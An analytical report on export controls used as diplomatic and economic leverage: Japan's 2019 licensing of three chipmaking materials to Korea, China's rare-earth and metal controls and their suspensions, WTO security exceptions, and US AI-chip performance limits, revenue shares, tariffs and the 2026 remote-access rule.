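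The two aims also give officials different reasons to lift restrictions. A ceasefire is a weak reason to resume sales of chips that were restricted because they guide missiles, but restrictions on jewellery meant to put pressure on Russia's leaders should end when those leaders relent. Economic pressure can end quickly. MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement* reports that in October 2026 President Trump waived a 500% tariff on Russia, along with sanctions on its leaders and top banks, a month after signing the law that contained them.

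Export controls could be the next measures eased in a settlement. In June 2024 BIS moved its Russia controls on listed technology, industrial goods and luxury goods into a single section of the regulations to make them easier to follow. It kept the industrial and luxury lists as separate supplements, so negotiators could still lift the controls on wood and jewellery while keeping those on chips.

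## Export licensing in political disputes: Japan and South Korea, China and the United States

The restrictions on Russia grew because officials kept adding goods to their lists, but in July 2019 Japan put pressure on South Korea by tightening licensing for three materials already on its control list. It began requiring Japanese companies to get a separate licence for each contract with a Korean buyer, while the materials' technical limits stayed the same.

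Korean factories used hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean silicon wafers, photoresist (a light-sensitive coating) to print circuits on them, and fluorinated polyimide to make smartphone displays. According to CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), a note from Japan's export-control information centre, the Wassenaar Arrangement lists only advanced grades of photoresist and polyimide, such as photoresist for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers need for the smallest circuits. The Australia Group lists hydrogen fluoride, an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin.

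Until then, an exporter with a bulk licence could ship to Korea for up to three years and checked its customers itself. Under the new arrangement, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) also examined each contract and a certificate stating how the buyer would use the material. METI allowed itself 90 days to decide, though CISTEC expected most answers sooner.

On 28 August Japan also removed Korea from its list of trusted destinations, the "white countries". According to Takayama's *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, Korea had joined the list in 2004 and was the only Asian country among its 27 members. Exports to trusted countries are exempt from the catch-all rule, which lets METI require a licence for goods on no control list if it fears they will be used in weapons. After the removal, METI could hold up the sale of almost any industrial product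 to Korea, though CISTEC expected it to do so rarely.

### Japan's reasons

When METI announced the change on 1 July, it cited "inadequate management" of exports to Korea and said that trust between the two countries had been "severely undermined". It did not disclose which cases it meant, as Takayama acknowledged while defending the measure.

The next day the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, described the move as proper export control for national security. But he complained that exchanges with Korea around the G20 summit in Osaka had not produced "satisfactory solutions", the Associated Press (2019) reported. The main dispute at the time was over forced labour during Japan's colonial rule of Korea. In October 2018 Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to pay 100 million won (about $88,000) to each of four plaintiffs. The company refused, and the court ordered the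 seizure of its assets in Korea. Japan argued that a 1965 treaty had already settled all such claims.

Trust is a legitimate consideration in export control, because a licensing office can't inspect every foreign factory and relies on the buyer's government to catch people who divert dangerous goods. Takayama pointed out that Japan and South Korea had stopped holding consultations on export controls, which would worry any licensing office. But a court ruling about wartime labour isn't evidence of where a Korean chip factory sends its hydrogen fluoride.

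The choice of materials is also hard to reconcile with a fear of diversion. Korea bought 63% of its imported hydrogen fluoride from China in 2018 and only 32% from Japan, so a Korean trader who wanted to supply a chemical weapons programme did not need the expensive, highly purified Japanese product. Japan could reply that it is responsible only for its own exports, and that Iran or North Korea might want the purified grade for other purposes.

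### What happened to the trade

The import shares come from Makioka and Zhang (2024). Their paper, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, also measures the effect of the new licences by comparing Japan's exports of each material to Korea with its exports of related chemicals and its sales to other countries. By this measure, exports of hydrogen fluoride to Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019, and they were still low in 2021. Makioka and Zhang also ran 1,000 placebo tests, repeating the calculation as if Japan had restricted some other product or destination. The fall in hydrogen fluoride was well outside the range of the placebo results.

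Exports of the other two materials hardly changed. The customs category for photoresist mixes the controlled grades with ordinary ones, and the controlled grades account for less than 1% of its volume. This mixing also explains why estimates of Korea's dependence differ so much. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Limit Damage from the Japan–South Korea Trade Dispute* put Japan's share of the world supply of fluorinated polyimide at 94%, while Makioka and Zhang found that Korea got 21% of its imports in the customs category that includes it from Japan. The higher figure is probably closer to Korea's dependence on Japan for the grades that chipmakers couldn't do without.

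Korean companies found other suppliers for some of what they needed, buying more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium grew about tenfold in a single quarter, mostly because the price per kilogram jumped, which suggests that buyers had switched to the expensive EUV grades. The Belgian supplier was a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR, so a Japanese firm still earned money from the trade, but METI no longer controlled it.

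The damage to Korea's chip industry was smaller than many had feared. METI announced the first individual licence on 8 August, five weeks after the change. A year later, The Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* found that both countries stood to lose in the long run. Makioka and Zhang found that the quantity of Korean chip exports fell at the end of 2019, but demand for memory chips was also weak then, and they treat the result as inconclusive.

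South Korea retaliated by taking Japan off its own list of trusted destinations. It also subsidised domestic production of the materials and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that September. It announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, then suspended that decision in November. Japan had justified its measure on security grounds, but the measure nearly led to Japan losing intelligence on North Korea's missiles.

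### The reversal in 2023

By the spring of 2020 Korea had addressed the weaknesses Japan had complained about by resuming talks on export controls, enlarging its licensing staff and strengthening its rules on unlisted goods. Japan kept the restrictions for almost three more years.

On 6 March 2023 Korea announced that a Korean foundation would pay the forced-labour plaintiffs instead of the Japanese companies. The same day, the two governments announced talks on the export restrictions. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the minister was asked whether the events were connected and called the two issues "completely unrelated". He said the talks were happening because Korea was willing to pause its WTO case.

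After three days of talks, METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) announced on 16 March that Korea's controls had improved and that bulk licences would return. By then METI had more than three years of individual licences as evidence, so the claim of improvement has some substance. But at a METI press conference the next day, Nishimura gave Korea's promise to withdraw its WTO complaint as another reason for the decision. *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, more plainly describes the withdrawal as something Seoul did "in return".

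A complaint in Geneva has no effect on the risk that someone will divert hydrogen fluoride, so this part of the settlement was bargaining. The Japanese minister's words are the evidence for this. The evidence for a link to forced labour is the timing and Suga's remarks in 2019, which is strong but circumstantial, and the Japanese government has always denied the connection.

Nishimura also objected to reports that Japan had "lifted" its controls. He was right. The three materials still needed licences, and only the type of licence had changed, as in 2019. Bulk licences became available again on 23 March, and Korea withdrew its complaint the same day. Korea returned to the trusted list on 21 July. The Nation's *Japan restores South Korea to export 'whitelist' after 4 years* reported that this would cut the time for exporting strategic materials from two or three months to about a week.

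### China's export control law

Japan reused a licensing system it had built with its supplier groups. China belongs to only one of the four main groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its recent mineral controls are based on its own Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020. The law covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, and any other goods, technology or services that affect national security or national interests. An exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce, which examines the buyer and the intended use. The government can also put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years.

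Regulations that took effect on 1 December 2024 merged China's separate dual-use lists into one. They also allow the Ministry of Commerce to control some goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese materials. The United States has long claimed a similar power over goods made with American technology.

Under the 2020 law, China may take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese security or interests. Because retaliation is one of the law's purposes, the timing of the Chinese measures is better evidence of their aims than their legality is.

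### From licences to a ban

In July 2023 China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, effective 1 August. Both metals have military uses, gallium in radar and germanium in infrared sights. The announcement also came days after the Netherlands published restrictions on chipmaking machines, and nine months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Exporters had to wait for their first licences, and Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August. China extended licensing to some graphite products in December 2023 and to antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024.

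In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China issued a notice aimed only at the United States. It banned exports of all dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. Under a separate clause covering other American users, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials were "not to be permitted in principle", and graphite faced stricter checks, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

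The military ban fits the purpose of dual-use controls, but the general ban on the four materials also stopped sales to makers of phone chargers and LED lamps. China could defend the general ban by arguing that its officials can't inspect American factories and that a civilian buyer might resell to a defence contractor. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why China could accept the risk of resale a year later, when it suspended the ban and its officials still couldn't inspect the factories.

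### Rare earths and the trade war

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which make magnets stronger or help them keep their strength when hot. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, to any country. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, reports that the disruption threatened factory production in both the United States and Europe. Ford stopped work at a car plant in Chicago for a week that May because it was short of magnets.

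The United States responded with licence requirements of its own. In May 2025 BIS sent is-informed letters to American companies that sold chip design software to China, and to others that shipped ethane there. Ethane is a component of natural gas that Chinese factories turn into plastic, and BIS cited a risk of military use. BIS withdrew the letters at the beginning of July, after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences, although the ethane was no safer than before. Officials had used a power meant for urgent security cases to create restrictions they could lift in a negotiation.

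China went much further on 9 October 2025, when it issued six notices under the Export Control Law and related statutes, according to ChemRadar's *China Temporarily Suspends Export Controls on Key Raw Materials* (2025). The notices added controls on five more rare earths and on superhard materials, lithium batteries, graphite for battery electrodes and equipment for processing rare earths.

One of the six notices covered goods that foreign companies made outside China. Certain magnets and other materials would have needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. The comparable American rule generally starts at 25% of a product's value, though it is stricter for some goods and destinations. The Chinese notice also required case-by-case review for buyers making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. The United States had set its own threshold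 for Chinese chip factories at 14 or 16 nanometres in 2022, and China seems to have copied the American figure for use against the United States.

These rules for foreign goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed a truce. According to Ganglani, Trump lowered tariffs, and in exchange China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy American soybeans and pause its rare-earth controls. On 7 November China suspended the six October notices for a year, and soon afterwards it suspended the general ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. The United States suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to any firm at least half owned by them.

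Both governments had justified these measures on security grounds, then bargained them away for concessions that did not affect the security risks. A subsidiary of a Chinese arms maker was as likely to pass on American technology after the truce as before it, and American soybean sales do not affect who uses Chinese rare earths in missiles.

### When the suspensions ran out

The suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and China renewed both for about two months. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October 2025 notices to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The trade truce expires the same day. On 24 November China extended the suspension of the general ban until 27 January.

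The ban on sales to American military users and the ordinary licence requirements stayed in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). She also noted that the suspension's new expiry date roughly matched that of the tariff deal. The suspension never covered the licensing of seven rare earths, in place since April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). American and European factories therefore still depend on Chinese export licences for their magnets.

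Chinese commentary is open about the diplomatic use of the controls. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Ministry of Commerce, described the extension as a sign of "goodwill and flexibility" in the talks. He also maintained that the controls serve national security. The system as a whole can serve both purposes, but a government doesn't normally show goodwill by relaxing a safeguard it believes it needs.

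Trump and Xi still had not settled their differences over AI chips and export controls when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States tightened its chip rules again a few days before the meeting and announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods a few days after. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Ganglani that the negotiations might run right up to the January deadline.

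### Why a licence can hurt so much

The sums involved are often small. In 2018, Korea imported about $509 million of goods from Japan in the three customs categories, while it exported more than $120 billion of chips. Japan had leverage because Korean chipmakers couldn't run their factories without the materials and couldn't quickly buy them elsewhere.

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of this kind of power. They argued that global networks tend to grow hubs because new users gain by joining where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they called the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international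 payments. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, after American pressure.

Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about finance and the internet, and a refinery isn't a network hub in quite the same sense, but minerals have chokepoints for similar reasons of scale and cost. Many countries have rare-earth ore, but refining it takes specialised skills and produces a lot of toxic waste. China does more than 90% of the refining, according to Global Rift. Gallium is mostly a by-product of making aluminium, so a high price can't increase supply until aluminium producers install extra equipment.

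*The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) describes a chip industry supply disruption in which nobody was targeting the buyers. A few companies in Ukraine supplied most of the purified neon that chipmakers need. When fighting began there in 2014, the price rose by 600%, and analysts estimated that new capacity would take years to build. Chipmakers paid the higher prices and recycled what neon they could.

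Individual licences also give officials information about an industry, something like the panopticon effect. To get one, a Japanese exporter had to show METI the contract and name the Korean user, so the ministry could see who was buying the best materials. In the 1990s, American officials also learned about the software industry from firms applying to export encryption.

Using export licensing as leverage tends to weaken it. Goodman and colleagues, then staff at the US International Trade Commission, found that Korean chipmakers would be uneasy about relying on licences that might change with politics, even if Japan granted them all. Korea's purchases of photoresist from Belgium show how quickly a buyer can sometimes find another supplier. They also show why legal authority matters as much as market share, since METI couldn't license shipments from Belgium.

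China's position in rare earths will probably last longer. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and built up stocks. Over a decade later, Japan had cut China's share of its rare-earth supply from roughly 90% to about 60%, but it still relied on China for most of its supply. Temporary suspensions of China's export controls make it harder to reduce this dependence, because new refineries elsewhere then have to compete with Chinese prices.

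### The security exception in trade law

WTO rules limit export licensing. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids most restrictions on exports other than taxes, and it requires each member to treat the others equally. Putting one country under stricter licensing than its neighbours appears to break the rule on equal treatment. To justify such measures, governments rely on Article XXI, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or other goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations".

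For decades governments disagreed about whether the words "which it considers" let the country invoking the security exception decide entirely for itself whether the exception applied. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in April 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security claim, and the United States interpreted the exception the same way.

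The panel held that it could review only part of the claim. It would decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and it held that political or economic differences alone don't amount to one. A member may largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the panel warned against relabelling trade interests as security. The measure must also be a plausible way of protecting the member's security interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014.

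Korea's complaint against Japan could have shown how this test applies to export controls. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO* reported that the WTO created a panel on 29 July 2020. Korea called the measures a "politically motivated, disguised restriction on trade", according to the South China Morning Post. Third World Network reported that Japan had earlier refused to discuss the economic effects at the WTO, saying its review concerned national security. CISTEC argued that Article XXI covers the supplier groups' controls in general.

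Japan would have struggled to show an emergency, since both countries are American allies and their dispute was mostly political. It would have had a better chance with the clause on goods that supply a military establishment, but the buyers were companies such as Samsung that wanted the materials for phones and memory chips. Korea withdrew the case before the panel ruled, so it is still undecided whether licensing of civilian dual-use goods fits any of the three situations, although governments have run such controls since CoCom. It is also unclear how a panel would treat mixed motives, such as when a minister cites both security and a diplomatic grievance in the same briefing.

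China's mineral controls also raise the question of whether a government that suspends a security measure in exchange for lower tariffs has shown that the measure wasn't necessary. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, which China had defended as a conservation measure, and China dropped them. It can now defend its export licences on security grounds instead, and the United States is badly placed to object because it maintains that no WTO panel may second-guess such a claim.

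Even a clear WTO ruling might not be binding. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, and the United States appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so the appeal kept the rulings from becoming binding. The European Union and China have agreed on a substitute appeal process for disputes between them, so a European complaint against China about the April 2025 licences could produce a binding ruling.

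## AI chip performance limits, revenue shares and tariffs

The American chip controls that China answered with its metal bans depend on one number, total processing performance (TPP). The annex to the January 2026 chip tariff, in the Federal Register, gives the full formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Many chips can also run faster by skipping zeros, and manufacturers often advertise that higher speed, but the formula doesn't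 count it.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H200, for example, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second when the chip skips zeros. Without skipping, the figure is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the 8 bits in each operation gives 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest licensing starts.

TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip reads from its memory or exchanges data with other chips. Large models run across many chips, and a chip generating answers for users spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia has made chips for China that took advantage of both omissions.

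### Supercomputer limits in the 1990s

Governments licensed computer exports by speed long before AI chips existed. From January 1996, an American company needed a licence to sell a computer faster than 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a civilian buyer in China or Russia. The limit for military buyers was 2,000. The government repeatedly raised the civilian limit, and in January 2002 President Bush announced an increase to 190,000. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years, compared with the 16-fold rise that doubling every 18 months would have produced.

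Widely sold computers had passed the performance limits. Manufacturers could make a fast server by putting more ordinary processors in one box, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so powerful that the government classed it as a weapon. A licensing office can't keep a foreign army from buying something that thousands of dealers sell. Computer companies lobbied hard for each increase in the limits and profited from it, but the failure of the controls was enough to justify the increases.

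### The 2022 limits and the chips designed around them

BIS introduced the AI chip limits in October 2022, arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons and military planning, and to carry out mass surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it had what is now called a TPP of 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. So officials had set the security threshold to fit a product too, but unlike the tariff, it also covered every faster chip with fast links.

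Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. The H800 could do as much arithmetic as the H100, the best chip Nvidia sold at the time, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test and added performance density. It also extended its controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and counters added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The original danger explains the new limit, as it does the raising of the supercomputer limits, because a slower link had turned out to be a small handicap.

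Nvidia then designed the H20 to have a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the 2023 limits could apply. Its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second was higher than the H100's, which made it good at running models, but it was poor at training them.

The chip controls had more than a military purpose from the start. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to deny Chinese companies the computing power for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military uses. Slowing a rival's industry was therefore close to the original aim, while raising money was a new one.

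### From a licence to a share of the sales

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was under every published limit. It said it was concerned that buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a report in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the licence requirement an important bargaining chip in the tariff dispute between the two countries. Later events support that reading. In July, with the H20 unchanged, the government said it would grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the chip was part of the deal with China over rare-earth magnets.

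In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under licence, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. President Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down. The payment would not change which models an H20 could run. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia had little H20 revenue to share, because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. It sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, and 15% of that is $7.5 million.

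In December 2025, President Trump offered to allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue. That share was larger than the one set for the H20, and the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). A month later, BIS moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000.

Some conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule have a clear security purpose. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia couldn't design another product just below the limit, as it had with the H20. Buyers must screen their own customers, and applicants must list remote users linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The volume cap, half of American sales, is harder to connect to a security risk, because it rises with those sales regardless of what Chinese laboratories could do with the chips.

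### Five chips and two windows

The tariff took effect on the same day as the January rule. Each of its two TPP bands, 14,000 to 17,500 and 20,800 to 21,100, comes with a range of memory bandwidth, and a chip owes the duty only if it falls inside one of these two windows on both measures. In the first window the bandwidth is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, and in the second it is between 5,800 and 6,200. Speeds published by Nvidia and AMD are enough to work out where their chips fall:

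| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Subject to the tariff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM module) | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, memory too slow |
| Nvidia H200 (SXM module) | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, first window |
| Nvidia H200 NVL (plug-in card) | 13,368 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | No, memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes, second window |

The H100 does arithmetic as fast as the H200, and the MI300X as fast as the MI325X, so the drafters needed memory bandwidth as well as TPP to separate each taxed chip from its predecessor. The second TPP window is only 300 points wide, about 1.4% of the MI325X's score. Windows this small practically single out two products. By this calculation, the windows leave out one version of the H200, the plug-in card, which may have been an oversight.

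All five chips are below the limits for case-by-case review, so BIS could license any of them for China on the same terms, but only two would owe the 25%. The tariff doesn't seem meant to discourage sales of dangerous chips, since it covers the H200 but not the MI300X, which has a higher TPP and faster memory. The export limit of 21,000 TPP also looks fitted to a product, since it is just 81 points above the MI325X. But that limit does work in the expected direction, because officials still presume denial for anything faster.

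### Why the payment is an import duty

Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court applied this clause strictly in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), when it struck down a harbour maintenance charge on exporters. The government had called the charge a user fee, but it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which had little to do with how much exporters used the harbour. A 15% or 25% share of a chip's price has even less to do with the cost of processing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

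Import duties are legal, and most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen never enters the United States. The January export rule solved this by offering case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and keeping the presumption of denial for shipments from anywhere else. A shipment that goes through an American laboratory has a real chance of getting a licence, but it also has to clear American customs, where the tariff applies.

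Two details show how well the rule and the tariff fit together. Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim nearly all the duty, a refund known as drawback, but clause 6 of the proclamation rules it out. Without that clause, the government would have had to return most of the duty. BIS also lets the laboratory test a sample from each batch but requires the whole batch to be exported from the United States. American inspectors could choose fair samples in Taiwan, so the laboratory would not need the full batch for that purpose, and the other chips would not have to cross the Pacific twice.

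The official reason for the tariff hardly fits the chips it applies to. The proclamation found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that its dependence on foreign production threatens national security. But H200s bound for China don't supply American demand, and most of those that do are exempt. The best defence of the tariff is that a chip made entirely in the United States would owe no duty, which gives Nvidia some reason to move production there.

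A court could find the arrangement unconstitutional. The government may tax goods that are later exported, as long as it taxes them like any others. But the exemptions here mean that the duty falls mainly on exported chips, which is close to what the Export Clause was written to prevent. The obvious plaintiff is Nvidia, but it had lobbied for permission to sell the chips and would risk losing that permission by suing.

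### Keeping China on American technology

The administration's case for the sales, which doesn't depend on the revenue, is that they keep Chinese developers using American technology. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using its programming tools, and switching to another company's chips takes work. If Chinese developers have to switch to Huawei's chips, they will improve Huawei's tools and fund better hardware that Huawei could sell worldwide. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Huang made the commercial version of this argument for years, and in April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

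This argument has some merit. By published estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, about four-fifths of the H200's, so Chinese companies have a reasonably fast domestic alternative. Beijing's behaviour suggests that it sees the dependence as real, because it has held back imports of the H200 even though Chinese companies are short of computing power.

Critics answer that the H200 would add to China's supply of chips without displacing Huawei's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H200 imports take no customers from it and only give Chinese laboratories more chips. Chinese production has grown since then, but the argument holds as long as demand exceeds supply. Critics also object to the precedent. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on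 the House committee on China, warned after the H20 deal that putting a price on security concerns signals to China and America's allies that those concerns are negotiable.

The critics have the stronger argument about the payment, whoever is right about the sales. A 25% duty makes the H200 more expensive in China and Huawei's chips more attractive, which works against the plan to keep Chinese developers on American hardware. The volume cap already limits how many chips China gets, so the only aim the duty clearly serves is raising revenue.

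### What China actually received

Almost no licensed chips reached China in the first half of 2026. Caixin reports that in mid-July Kessler described deliveries as very limited. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments, but that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported at the end of August that Nvidia's forecasts still included no data-centre sales in China.

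Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips and systems to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. The duty would have been about $600 million if customs officers valued the goods at their full sale price, and less if they used a lower import value.

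On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive the week before, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was withholding approval for large imports.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold all of them in the October quarter, the price would have been at most $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 normally costs. So either most of the stockpile was still unsold or the count is too high. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

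Given these numbers, the arrangement is a poor way to raise revenue or keep China dependent on American chips. Both aims required the cooperation of Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to stop needing those chips and so had little reason to let them pay a 25% surcharge to the US government.

### The November 2026 rule on remote data centres

A Chinese company could also use American chips without importing any. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced chips even for data centres in other countries. But they could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned, for example in Malaysia.

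The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, significant means a combined TPP above 12 million, with linked data centres counted together. That limit is equivalent to 758 H200s, or a little more than a third of the capacity of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which had a combined TPP of about 32 million. Data centres that already provide more than the limit to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

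The rule is mostly routine maintenance of an existing control. Companies can train models as well on rented chips as on their own, and BIS named dangers including better weapons and cyber-espionage. Officials review applications case by case, as they do for the H200. Chinese companies that rented chips abroad also avoided the 25% duty, so the rule could have pushed them towards the taxed chips, but Nvidia stopped selling those to China the day after BIS filed the rule. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat, though an operator could move the same chips to other work, for which it would need a licence.

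Other parts of the rule affect trade more directly. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies there if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. The exemption has a security reason, since American officials can investigate American companies more easily, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage. BIS also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which would use trade barriers to enforce export controls.

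The rule was also unusual because BIS didn't write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule before. The treasury secretary had led the 2025 trade talks with China, so a department that helped draft the control also had experience of trading controls away. Nothing in the new rule's legal text suggests it was meant for bargaining, and its threshold fits the stated danger. It would be stronger evidence of bargaining if Washington suspended the rule in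 exchange for something unrelated, as it did with its rule on the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

BIS also used the November rule to remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including entry 4E091, which controlled model weights based on the computing power used to train the model.

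## The 10^26 training-compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS reused this threshold to decide which models' weights needed an export licence. BIS deleted that control, entry 4E091, in November 2026.

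Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 H100s would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. No known model had used that much compute when Biden signed the order. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 used about a fifth as much.

### Two rules with one number

| | Executive Order 14110 | AI Diffusion Rule |
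|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^26 operations |
| Who had a duty | Developers of these models | Anyone sending closed weights abroad |
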